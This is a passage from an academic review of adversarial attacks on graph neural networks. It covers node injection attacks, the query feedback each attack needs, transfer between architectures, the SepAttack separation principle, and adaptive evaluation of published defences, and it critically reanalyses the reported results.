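The noise in the features matters too. It has a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, although most features of a real paper are zero. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) reproduced NIPA's poisoning results with this noise and attributed the results to it. When they adapted NIPA to evasion and rounded the features to zeros and ones, it did about as well on Citeseer as injecting a random node. But the change to evasion also removed the influence of false labels, so rounding may not be the only cause of the weaker performance.

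### When the policy also designs the features

*Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan et al., 2022) introduces G2A2C, an evasion attack that learns both the features and the edges of the nodes it injects. It queries the victim and uses no surrogate. One network takes the part of the graph within two hops of the target and generates the features of a new node. A second network chooses where to attach the node, and a third predicts the reward. Creating the node gives no reward, because an isolated node doesn't affect other nodes. The reward for each link is the increase in the victim's loss, plus a bonus if the prediction flips. A further term in the training loss penalises features that differ too much from those of real nodes.

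In the main experiment, the attacker could add one node with one edge per target. Ju and colleagues also gave G2A2C's features to a version of Nettack that chooses the edge with a surrogate GCN, so that the features and the choice of edge could be varied separately. The table gives the misclassification rate (%) of a two-layer GCN. The Reddit graph is a sample of 10,004 nodes.

| Features | Choice of edge | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Reddit |
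|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 18.4 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 8.5 |
| Random | Nettack | 24.3 | 32.1 | 46.7 | 31.2 |
| G2A2C | Nettack | 27.4 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 63.2 |
| G2A2C | G2A2C | 36.3 | 49.4 | 74.1 | 98.7 |

Learned features add between 3 and 32 points, and learned edges add between 9 and 36. Ju and colleagues take the gain from edges as proof that the policy chooses edges well. But G2A2C trains its feature and edge networks together, so the features may work better where it usually attaches its nodes than elsewhere. Ju and colleagues also omit the simplest control, which is to give the new node G2A2C's features and link it directly to the target.

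A simple calculation suggests that this control will do well. Take a two-layer GNN with plain averages, and let d be the number of nodes in the target's group, which consists of the target and its friends. If the new node links to the target, a random walk from the target reaches the new node in the first step with probability 1/(d + 1) and then stays there with probability 1/2. The new node's share in the target's final value is therefore more than 1/(2(d + 1)). If the new node links to one of the target's friends instead, the walk reaches that friend with probability 1/d and then the new node with probability at most 1/3, because the friend's group contains at least the friend, the target and the new node. The share is then at most 1/(3d). The direct link therefore gives more influence for any target with at least one friend, so with one target and one edge, a policy has little to learn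 about where to attach the node.

The two later attacks use this answer as a fixed rule. *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) presents TEANI, which always links the new node to the target. Its policy, trained with PPO, adds one feature at a time, such as one word in a bot's profile, and is rewarded for the resulting increase in the victim's loss. On Cora, TEANI raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 18.4% to 59.7%, while a random injection raised it to 19.5%. Both injections added one node and one edge, so nearly all of the effect comes from the choice of features.

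Zhao and Zhang report 36.3% for G2A2C on the same task. However, they probably copied their figures for G2A2C, G-NIA and TDGIA (an injection attack that picks its edges by a fixed rule) from Ju and colleagues instead of rerunning the attacks, because the figures match to the decimal in all 18 cases that the two papers share. This affects the comparison on Citeseer, where the unattacked GCN has an error rate of 28.7% in Zhao and Zhang's paper and 21.1% in Ju and colleagues' paper. TEANI's misclassification rate there is 14.8 points higher than G2A2C's, but the difference falls to 7.2 points after subtracting the unattacked GCN's error rate in each paper.

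*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* presents TIRBA, an actor-critic method that again fixes the first edge to the target. Its policy for choosing further neighbours is used only if the new node may have more than one edge. The main experiments allow one, so in them TIRBA learns only how to design features. It finds the victim model's second most likely class for the target, averages the features of accessible nodes in that class, and steers the new node's features towards this average. For example, if the platform's model rates "journalist" as the second most likely class for a spammer, the bot would get a typical journalist's profile.

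TIRBA had the highest misclassification rate in all 16 combinations of four citation graphs and four victim architectures. Against a GCN on Cora it reached 63.8%, compared with 48.0% for a gradient-based injection attack and 33.1% for G2A2C. When the experimenters removed one component at a time, removing the class average weakened the attack most, which is consistent with the attack depending mainly on the features. The misclassification rate rose and then levelled off as they added edges, but they did not compare learned neighbours with random or low-degree ones. They also did not include TEANI, the closest competitor, in the comparison. On PubMed, random injection alone raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 23.7% to 62.8%, more than half of the increase achieved by TIRBA, which reached 88.8%.

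All three attacks did well against several architectures. However, the policy gets its rewards from the model it attacks, so these results do not show that it would work on a model it was not trained against. Testing this would require training the policy on one victim model and then using it on another without further queries.

### A generator in place of a policy

The attacker can also train a network, such as Tao and colleagues' G-NIA, to design a complete node in one pass. G-NIA generates the new node's features from the surrogate model's representation of the target and the surrogate's weights for the target's class and the most likely wrong class. It then uses these features to score the target and its direct neighbours as places to attach the node. The training loss is the surrogate's classification margin on the target, and gradients flow from this loss through the surrogate into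 the network. G-NIA therefore needs labels and a surrogate, but no queries.

Tao and colleagues trained the generator on 80% of the nodes and tested it on the other 20%. With one node and one edge, and with the victim GCN also used as the surrogate, the attack made the GCN misclassify 99.9% of test nodes on a sample of Reddit and 85.6% on Citeseer. Optimising the attack separately for each target reached 100% and 87.0%. On new targets, the generator thus lost almost none of the possible effect, whereas RL-S2V lost a third or more. However, the two experiments allow very different changes, and G-NIA has the advantage of using gradients.

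Choosing neighbours matters more when one new node has to fool several targets. Tao and colleagues tried groups of three targets at most two hops apart, and allowed the new node several edges. On Reddit, G-NIA reached a misclassification rate of 92.6%, compared with 5.4% for linking to random nodes near the targets and 5.6% for preferring well-connected ones. But both of these rules gave the new node the features of a randomly chosen real node, so the comparison does not show how well they would do with G-NIA's features.

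G-NIA's results on Citeseer also differ widely between papers. Ju and colleagues measured 36.5% on a GCN, while Tao and colleagues originally reported 85.6%. Ju and colleagues' claim that G2A2C is stronger depends on the lower number. Tao and colleagues used only the largest connected part of Citeseer and trained on many more nodes, which may explain some of the gap. The two papers' results on Reddit are much closer, at 99.9% and 94.6%.

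Evolutionary search avoids training. Dai and colleagues' version keeps a population of 100 altered graphs for each target. In each of ten rounds, it selects the graphs with the highest loss, combines their edge changes and randomly moves one end of some changed edges. It lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.2%, the same as RL-S2V on targets it could query. The search produces nothing the attacker could reuse, so every new target requires about 1,000 evaluations of the victim model. GRAPHTEXTACK, a 2025 injection attack on GNNs whose node features come from a language model, also uses evolutionary search. It searches over the new nodes' links and features together, so a high success rate does not by itself show that the choice of neighbours was responsible.

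### What the victim must reveal

The attacks that learn from the victim differ in what feedback they need and how often they need it. The table lists the feedback each one gets during one attempt at a target, or at a whole graph for ReWatt.

| Attack | Feedback | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | predicted label | once, after the last change |
| ReWatt | predicted label | after every rewiring |
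| Gao and Xiao | loss | after every edge change, and for every similar node tried |
| G2A2C | class probabilities | after every new edge |
| TEANI | class probabilities | after every new feature |
| TIRBA | class probabilities | after every new edge |
| NIPA | accuracy of the attacker's own model | after every new edge |
| G-NIA | gradients of a surrogate | at every training step |

The papers on G2A2C, TEANI and TIRBA all present query access as the realistic alternative to a surrogate, but none reports the total number of queries. TEANI, for example, would need a million queries if it trained on 1,000 targets, 50 times each, and chose 20 features per attempt. A service that limits or monitors requests could stop the training well before the policy was any good.

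The attacker also has to make each trial change before querying the model, which on a benchmark only means editing a file. On a live social network, the attacker would have to register the bot, fill in its profile, befriend the target and wait for the platform to reclassify the target for every trial. The method is realistic only if the attacker can submit hypothetical graphs to the victim model or practise on a copy of it, and an attacker with a copy could use its gradients instead.

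## Why would an attack built on one architecture work on another?

An attacker who uses a surrogate model to plan an attack may not know the victim model's architecture. The attack then works only if the two models share a weakness, which could lie in how they spread information over the graph or in which features they rely on.

### The case for transfer

Ma and colleagues write one layer of a general GNN as a weighted sum over a node and its neighbours, in which architectures differ only in the weight each neighbour gets. Similarly, Di Giovanni and colleagues bound influence in GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN with a single formula. GraphSAGE divides each link by the receiving node's degree, so its weights differ in size from those of GCN and GIN, but all three models give zero weight to the same pairs of nodes. A bot three hops from a target therefore can't affect it in a two-layer model of any of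 these types.

*Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) bases its attack on what different architectures have in common. It treats five models as graph filters, operations that spread features along the edges, and attacks the filter without using labels or predictions. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) attributes the success of its GCN-based attack against a GAT to the message passing that both architectures use.

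The argument about features is that models trained on the same data should learn to use the same evidence. If the word "prize" separates spammers from genuine accounts, most accurate models will probably use it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on small synthetic networks. The networks had to represent more classes than they had dimensions, such as seven classes in two dimensions. Evidence for one class therefore also affected the scores of others, and attacks exploited these overlaps.

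When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%, and correlations that fixed the whole arrangement raised it to 98%. These networks did not use graph data, and the later experiments used image classifiers, so the results show how transfer can arise but do not measure how often it does in GNNs.

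Direct comparisons of GNNs disagree about how similar their internal representations are. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) compared GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and ClusterGCN (a GCN trained on parts of the graph) on a network of Amazon products. It concluded that architectures trained on the same task have similar internal representations. But the similarity was clearest between GCN and ClusterGCN, which differ only in how they are trained.

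In *Enhancing Graph Neural Networks*, Agbaje, Mitra and colleagues (2025) found much less similarity on Citeseer. Their measure equals 1 when two layers represent the data in the same way, apart from rotation and scale.

| Models compared | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GCNs | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| GCN and GAT | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| GCN and GraphSAGE | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

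Even two GCNs with different starting weights had quite different second layers, but their predictions are more stable. *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that retrained copies of the same GNN disagreed on 3% to 4% of nodes on most datasets, and on over 10% on Citeseer. Models can therefore reach the same answers through different internal representations. Transfer depends on whether the same change to the input changes both models' answers, which neither comparison of representations measured.

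### The case against

Models with the same reach can still differ in which nodes matter most. Suppose account X has three friends with no other links, while account Y has five friends who each have nine other friends. The table shows the total weight that one layer gives each account's data when updating that account and its friends.

| Account | GCN | Plain average | Sum, as in GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
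| X | 1.31 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Y | 0.78 | 0.62 | 6 |

An attacker who plans on a GCN would choose X, but Y has more influence under the sum aggregation that a GIN uses. Y may still not be the better choice against a GIN, because Y's friends also add up more data from others, so their scores may be harder to overturn.

*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) derives upper limits on the damage from feature attacks, and these limits differ between architectures in a similar way. The limit for a GCN depends on walks weighted by degree, while the limit for a GIN grows with the largest degree in the graph. The GIN limit is loose, since it stays above zero even when the attacker changes nothing.

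Xu and colleagues describe the effect of attention as a random walk biased towards some neighbours. A profile edit that works on a GCN may therefore lead a GAT to give the bot less weight. Defences that prune edges, such as *GNNGuard* (2020), can remove the link altogether. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports a test of transferred attacks on Cora-ML in which GNNGuard kept 69.9% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for a GCN.

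Skip connections change how far influence travels. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, makes the random walk stay at its current node more often. In the earlier chain of three accounts, the bot's share in the target's final value falls from 1/6 to 1/24 if the walker skips each move with probability 1/2. JK-Net can also vary the range of influence from node to node.

These differences may explain why *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks generally transferred poorly between classical GNNs, except for those built on a GAT.

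### The separation principle

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, split a feature attack into a part that depends on the graph and a part that depends on the model. They start, as Nettack does, by removing the nonlinear functions from a GCN with L layers. If the attacker adds a matrix ΔX to the features, the class scores then change by exactly Â^L ΔX W, where Â again holds the GCN's degree weights and W the combined weights of all layers. The attacker solves

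$$\max_{\Delta X}\;\left\|\hat{A}^{L}\,\Delta X\,W\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma$$

The constraint limits the sum of squared feature changes to γ. Flipping a binary feature adds 1 to this sum, so γ is the maximum number of flips, although the simplified problem also allows fractional flips. The objective measures the largest total shift, over all nodes, along any one direction in the space of class scores.

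Theorem 1 gives an optimal solution for a connected graph:

$$\Delta X^{\star} = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\|\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\|_2}\;w_1^{T}$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, so D̃^(1/2)**1** lists the square root of each node's degree, where the degree includes the node's link to itself. The vector w₁ is the leading left singular vector of W, the mix of features that the weights amplify most. Every node's features therefore change in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of its degree.

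The solution is a product of a pattern over nodes and a pattern over features because Â^L mixes only nodes and W mixes only features. Â^L can amplify a pattern by a factor of at most 1, and W by at most its largest singular value, so the shift in the scores can't exceed √γ times these two factors. The attacker reaches this limit by combining the node pattern that Â^L preserves best with the feature pattern that W amplifies most. Mafi and colleagues prove this by writing ΔX in terms of the eigenvectors of Â, then showing that dividing the budget among several of them never helps.

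A hub with three friends who have no other links shows where the square root comes from. The hub's degree is 4 and each friend's is 2, so the best changes are in the ratio of 2 to 1.41. In a GCN layer, the hub keeps a quarter of its own change, which is 0.5, and receives 0.5 from each friend, for a total of 2. Each friend keeps 0.71 and receives 0.71 from the hub, for a total of 1.41. The layer thus passes on the pattern without loss, and so does every later layer. Other ways of spending the same budget lose something:

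| Allocation | Change to hub | Change to each friend | Sum of squares before | Sum of squares after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of degree | 2.00 | 1.41 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Equal | 1.58 | 1.58 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Hub only | 3.16 | 0 | 10 | 4.4 |

The exact allocation hardly matters in this small graph, as long as the attacker changes all nodes in the same direction.

The theorem concerns the size of the shift in scores, not the number of errors. In the linearised model, the optimal attack moves every node's scores in the same direction, for example towards "genuine". That can make the model misclassify spammers, but it can't change the result for accounts already classified as genuine. Reversing the sign of the change produces an equally large shift the other way, so in the experiments Mafi and colleagues try both signs and keep the more damaging one.

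They also argue that the linearised optimum is an upper limit on what any attack could achieve on the nonlinear model. This is not true in general. Suppose a model adds two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where x is a feature. The output is the absolute value of x, which an attacker can change, but in the linearised version the two units cancel and the output is always zero. The theorem therefore solves only the simplified problem, and experiments are needed to show how well its solution works on a real GCN.

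### What carries over by construction

The graph part depends only on degrees, so it gives the same list for any victim model on the same graph, though not necessarily the best list for that model. The square root comes from the GCN's particular weights. For sum aggregation, the same reasoning gives the leading eigenvector of Ã, which favours nodes linked to other well-connected nodes. For many layers of plain averaging, it gives changes proportional to the degree. With attention, degrees alone don't determine the best list.

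The weight part comes from the surrogate's training and may not suit the victim. If the victim is another linearised GCN with combined weights W′, the attack shifts its scores by √γ‖w₁ᵀW′‖. The shift is large if W′ also amplifies w₁ and zero if W′ maps w₁ to zero. Mafi and colleagues therefore predict that the attack will transfer to the extent that the two models share w₁.

Standardising node embeddings before classifying them might remove much of the effect of the separation principle's attack. That attack pushes all nodes in the same direction, and standardising cancels any shift common to all nodes. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) studied models meant to work on many different graphs and found that this step protected one of them from an attack that relied on such a shift.

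### The transfer tests

Mafi and colleagues built SepAttack, the attack based on the theorem, using a two-layer GCN and applied it unchanged to a GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JK-Net. The GCN had 16 hidden units and was trained on 10% of the nodes. They averaged the results over five random seeds. The transfer ratio is the accuracy the unseen model loses divided by the accuracy the GCN loses, so 100% means both lose the same amount.

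SepAttack transferred almost perfectly on the two graphs with continuous features. Its transfer ratios were 97.5% to 101.6% on Cora-ML, where the GCN lost 57.4 points, and 99.5% to 103.8% on PubMed, where it lost 43.7. But two gradient attacks on the features, 40-step PGD and the single-step fast gradient method (FGM), also had ratios within six points of 100%. Under PGD, the GCN lost 76.2 points on Cora-ML and 64.1 on PubMed, so PGD also did more damage than SepAttack to the unseen models. The near-perfect ratios are therefore not evidence that SepAttack has any special advantage.

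On Cora and Citeseer, which have binary features, SepAttack transferred much worse than the gradient attacks. The table gives the transfer ratios (%) and how many points of accuracy the GCN lost.

| Graph | Attack | GCN loss | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SepAttack | 17.2 | 50 | 27 | 52 | 73 |
| Cora | PGD | 23.0 | 79 | 75 | 76 | 92 |
| Cora | FGM | 16.0 | 77 | 70 | 70 | 91 |
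| Citeseer | SepAttack | 12.5 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 43 |
| Citeseer | PGD | 24.1 | 66 | 77 | 64 | 88 |
| Citeseer | FGM | 18.1 | 63 | 75 | 57 | 86 |

SepAttack's range is 21% to 69% in the paper's main text but 20% to 73% in its table. Against APPNP on Citeseer, SepAttack lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points, while PGD lowered it by about 15.

Mafi and colleagues attribute the contrast to architectures sharing w₁ on continuous features but not on binary ones. They didn't compare w₁ between architectures, though, so their only evidence is the transfer result they are trying to explain. They also suggest that gradient attacks transfer better because they re-optimise at each step, but this can't explain FGM, which has only one step. A more likely reason is that gradient attacks can push each node in its own direction, so they don't need all models to share a single direction.

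The strength of the attack may also explain part of the contrast. If SepAttack pushes all nodes far enough in one direction, any model that responds to the change will put nearly every node in the same class. Accuracy then falls to that class's share of the nodes, whatever the architecture. This may have happened on Cora-ML, which has seven classes, and PubMed, which has three, where SepAttack reduced the GCN's accuracy to 28.1% and 42.4%. On Cora and Citeseer, accuracy stayed above 60%. All the transfer tests used the same total change, √γ = 10. Testing smaller attacks on Cora-ML and PubMed would show whether the ratios stay high.

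The same total can also have different effects in different experiments. In the transfer test, SepAttack left the GCN at 65.4% on Cora. In a separate test of a defence, with the same total but fewer training nodes, it left an undefended GCN at 16.0%. Differences in feature scaling could cause such a gap, and could also make the attack stronger on the continuous graphs than on the binary ones.

The four unseen models also leave out the hardest case. None of them resembles GIN, which sums neighbours' features without normalisation, and none prunes edges.

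### Which part does the damage?

Mafi and colleagues tested whether the attack needs both parts by replacing each with random numbers while keeping the total change at 10. The table shows the GCN's accuracy (%).

| Graph | No attack | Both random | Degree part only | Weight part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Citeseer | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 62.1 |
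| Cora-ML | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 74.3 | 28.1 |
| PubMed | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 42.4 |

The weight part alone causes a drop of about 11 points on the two continuous graphs. Adding the degree part makes that drop about five times as large on Cora-ML and four times as large on PubMed, but the degree part has no effect without a good feature direction.

The comparison with random allocation makes degrees look more important than they are, because random allocation gives some nodes positive changes and others negative ones, which partly cancel when a GCN averages over neighbours. When Mafi and colleagues kept w₁ but gave every node an equal change, the attack was only 3 to 10 points weaker than SepAttack. Most of the gain over random allocation therefore comes from changing all nodes in the same direction, as in the example of the hub.

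On PubMed, an attack that ignored degrees and weights and spread its changes equally over all nodes and features did slightly more damage than SepAttack at the largest budget. This further weakens the claim that SepAttack transfers on PubMed because the models share w₁.

The ablation appears to use fractional changes on the binary graphs, since it fixes the total size of the change instead of the number of flips. A total of 10 spread over Cora's 2,708 papers is an average change of 0.19 per paper. Adding a single word is a change of 1, so an attacker couldn't make those edits to real papers.

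### Single targets and speed

For attacks on one target, Mafi and colleagues derive a different product. Its graph part is each accessible node's influence on the target after L layers, and its weight part is the difference between the weights for the runner-up class and the true class. They then make the whole flips that score highest. These tests therefore don't evaluate the square-root rule or w₁.

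Each of five runs attacked 40 correctly classified nodes per graph. Direct attacks edited the target node, and influence attacks edited only its neighbours. The comparison included Nettack and IG-Attack, which averages gradients over several points between the original and changed features. The table gives success rates (%) and time per target.

| Attack | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | Cora, time | Citeseer, 1 flip | Citeseer, 5 flips | Citeseer, time |
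|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack, direct | 13.0 | 23.0 | 5 ms | 8.5 | 19.5 | 12 ms |
| SepAttack, influence | 9.5 | 19.0 | 6 ms | 7.5 | 15.5 | 13 ms |
| Nettack, direct | 8.0 | 19.5 | 352 ms | 5.5 | 10.5 | 417 ms |
| Nettack, influence | 6.0 | 16.5 | 407 ms | 5.0 | 10.0 | 489 ms |
| IG-Attack, direct | 3.5 | 13.0 | 154 s | 2.0 | 6.0 | 524 s |

SepAttack had the highest success rate for every budget from one to five flips, in both modes and on both graphs. With five direct flips and 200 attacks on each graph, it succeeded 7 more times than Nettack on Cora and 18 more times on Citeseer.

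SepAttack's lead over Nettack probably doesn't come from a better choice of nodes. A direct attack has only one node to edit, and Nettack already ranks feature flips by the same difference between class weights. With the same weights and the same permitted flips, the two attacks should make nearly the same choices. However, Mafi and colleagues classify SepAttack as white-box and Nettack as gray-box, and the original Nettack also rejects words that don't fit the target's existing ones. Better information or looser rules could account for SepAttack's lead.

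SepAttack was about 70 times as fast as Nettack on Cora and 35 times as fast on Citeseer in direct mode. It was more than 30,000 times as fast as IG-Attack on both datasets.

### Heterophilous graphs and a defence

Mafi and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small heterophilous graphs of university web pages. SepAttack's average misclassification rate was 6.5 to 11.9 points higher than the best gradient attack's. Its results also varied less between seeds, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 6.5 points, compared with 22.3 for PGD on Texas and 10.2 on Wisconsin.

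These graphs don't seem to meet the theorem's conditions, though. Mafi and colleagues give the largest eigenvalue of Â as about 2.2 to 2.3, but their proof shows that it must be 1 if every link goes in both directions. Links between web pages often go only one way, which could explain the discrepancy. SepAttack's success on these graphs is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

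SepAT, a defence based on the same formula, trains a GCN to keep its outputs stable when SepAttack changes the features in either direction. Under SepAttack, it raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Mafi and colleagues didn't test it against attacks designed to use other directions.

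### When the attacker controls only a few nodes

The optimal attack in Theorem 1 changes the features of every node in the graph, but not the edges. If an attacker can access only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues apply the square-root rule to just those nodes. They call this a heuristic and don't claim it is optimal. In a test with 100 randomly chosen nodes, it did more damage than equal or random changes to the same nodes.

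That test shows how to divide a budget among nodes the attacker already has, but it doesn't show which nodes to acquire. Under the theorem's objective, the best single node may not have a high degree. Take a one-layer GCN and a change of size 1. If the attacker edits one of two accounts linked only to each other, both accounts shift by 1/2, and the squares of the shifts add up to 0.5. If the attacker edits a hub with 99 friends who each have 99 links, 100 accounts shift by 1/100 each, and the squares add up to 0.01. The objective is higher for an account in the isolated pair, although an attacker who wants many errors may do better with the hub if the change is strong enough. An attacker with a handful of bots still needs a separate rule for choosing nodes, such as GC-RWCS.

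## How well do attacks transfer in experiments?

In a transfer test, an experimenter builds an attack on one model, called the source model, and measures the damage it does to others. The source model plays the part of the attacker's surrogate. A complete test has five steps:

1. Train the source model and attack it within a fixed budget.
2. Keep the altered graph exactly as it is.
3. For an evasion attack, give this graph to victim models that have already trained on the clean one. For a poisoning attack, train every victim from scratch on the altered graph.
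4. Record how much accuracy each victim loses.
5. Attack each victim directly with the same budget and compare the losses.

Without the last step, a weak attack can seem to transfer well. The table shows the accuracy losses, in percentage points, from two hypothetical attacks.

| Attack | Source model loses | Unseen victim loses | Transfer ratio | Victim loses under direct attack | Share of direct damage |
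|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 100% | 30 | 13% |
| B | 40 | 24 | 60% | 30 | 80% |

Attack A has a perfect transfer ratio because it hardly harms either model. Attack B has a lower ratio but does six times as much damage to the victim, nearly as much as an attacker with full access could do. SepAttack's transfer ratios compare damage to the victim with damage to the source model, so they don't show how close its attacks come to what an attacker with full access could do.

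The share of direct damage can also be misleading. If the direct attack is poorly designed, the share will be too high and can even exceed 100%.

### New nodes against unknown defences

KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition, closely resembled a real black-box attack. Entrants could add up to 500 papers, each with up to 100 links, to a citation graph of 659,574 papers, and had to lower the models' accuracy on 50,000 target nodes. They could see the graph and the training labels but not the models. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) used the competition's data to test its injection attack, an evasion attack with continuous features, against the 12 best defences entrants had submitted.

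TDGIA decides where to attach new nodes by a rule meant to suit several architectures. Zou and colleagues combine the weights that a GCN and an averaging GraphSAGE would give the new neighbour, with d_v for the degree of target v and b for that of the new node:

$$\lambda_v = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v\, b}} + \frac{0.1}{d_v}$$

With b = 100, a target with one link scores 0.19, one with four links scores 0.07 and one with 100 links scores 0.01, so TDGIA connects the new nodes mostly to targets with few links. The source model affects this choice slightly, because TDGIA raises the score of targets that the source model classifies confidently. Its main role is to supply the gradients for designing the new nodes' features.

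The experimenters repeated the attack with seven source models. The table shows how many points of accuracy the 12 defences lost on average. The competition's own average gives the most weight to the most robust defences.

| Source model | Loss, competition's average | Loss, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| APPNP | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| GIN | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| RGCN (a GCN designed to resist attacks) | 6.0 | 8.3 |
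| SGC | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| TAGCN (a GCN that combines several distances per layer) | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Best attack entered in the competition | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Attacks built on a GCN transferred best, probably because most other GNNs derive from it, as Zou and colleagues suggest. If so, the result depends on which defences people entered in the competition, and another source model might work better against a set with fewer relatives of the GCN. The design of the attack mattered more than the source model, since TDGIA beat every competition entry even when built on GraphSAGE.

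Success against an undefended model was a poor guide to success against a defended one. Most of the top entries could cut an undefended GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to less than 35%, but none lowered the competition's average by more than 3.7 points against the 12 defences.

The test was also slightly easier than a real attack. Most of the defences filtered out nodes with close to 100 links, so Zou and colleagues limited their new nodes to 88 links each. An attacker who knew nothing about the defences could have lost many new nodes to this filter. They also did not attack the 12 defences directly, so it is unknown how much of the possible damage TDGIA achieved.

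### Poisoned edges between plain architectures

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* used Metattack to flip 5% of the edges and retrained the victims on the result. It includes the comparison with a direct attack in its score:

$$\text{ATR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after transferred attack} - \text{accuracy after direct attack}}{\text{accuracy after direct attack}}$$

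A score of zero means the two attacks do equal damage, and a higher score means the transferred attack is weaker. If a direct attack leaves a victim at 60% and a transferred one leaves it at 66%, the score is 0.10.

By this measure, only attacks built on a GAT transferred well. The GCN was easy to attack. Transferred attacks fell furthest short of direct attacks against GAT and APPNP.

These differences may be small in practice. On Cora, the study reports that a GCN's accuracy is 73.5% without an attack and 69.7% with 5% of the edges changed. If the second figure comes from the direct attack, a transferred attack with no effect would score only 0.05. The ranking of source models on that graph would then depend on differences of at most a few points of accuracy.

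A high score is also ambiguous, because it can come from a resistant victim or from an unusually strong direct attack. In the same results for Cora, GAT lost 5.5 points of accuracy and APPNP lost 5.4, compared with 3.8 for GCN and 2.9 for GraphSAGE. GAT and APPNP still ended with higher accuracy than the other two, mainly because they started higher.

The study also compared GCNs of different depths. Attacks built on a shallower GCN did more damage to a deeper one than attacks built on the deeper one itself. The direct attack was therefore not the strongest available, even though it had full access to the deeper model. Metattack has to compute gradients through the victim's whole training, which may be harder with more layers.

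Differences in accuracy under attack can be hard to attribute to architecture. With two changes per target on PubMed, Nettack left three of the eight victim models, including the GCN, at 28% to 30% accuracy, while the other five stayed above 73%. SGC was one of those five, at 74.6%, even though Nettack uses that type of model to choose its changes. The gap seems more likely to come from the experimental set-up, or from chance in the choice of targets, than from architecture.

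### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Researchers also usually evaluate defences with transferred attacks. They typically run Nettack or Metattack on a linearised GCN, then check how well the defended model performs on the altered graph. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences by strategy and chose seven, usually the most cited of each type. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, its parameters and its defence.

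| Defence | How it works | How the adaptive attack deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common | ignores edges that the filter would delete |
| SVD-GCN | keeps only the broad patterns in the adjacency matrix | favours edges that survive this simplification |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaned-up graph during training | plans on several models with different random starts |
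| GNNGuard | weakens or removes edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | moves the filter so that gradients still reach the removed edges |
| RGCN | gives less weight to features about which it is uncertain | follows the model's gradients directly |
| GRAND | trains on randomly thinned features that it spreads over the graph | keeps the random choices fixed and starts from an attack on ProGNN |
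| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median | computes gradients for all possible edges and starts from an attack on another model |

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their experiments on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five data splits each. In untargeted attacks, the attacker could flip up to 15% of the edges. In targeted attacks, the limit was twice the target's degree. Each split had 120 targets, from nodes with one link to nodes with 15 to 25 links. The experiments covered both evasion and poisoning, and the researchers tuned each defence's settings to make it as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph.

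Robustness was on average 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN in the untargeted tests. SVD-GCN failed most severely. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when only 2% of the edges were changed. GRAND still helped on Citeseer, but less clearly on Cora-ML.

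For untargeted attacks, the 40% is a reduction in a model's lead over a simple neural network that ignores the edges, not in its accuracy. The lead is measured over the range of budgets where the model is ahead. Suppose the simple network is right 65% of the time and a defence averages 80% under transferred attacks, a lead of 15 points. If the range of budgets stays the same, a robustness 40% lower means a lead of 9 points, or an average accuracy of 74%.

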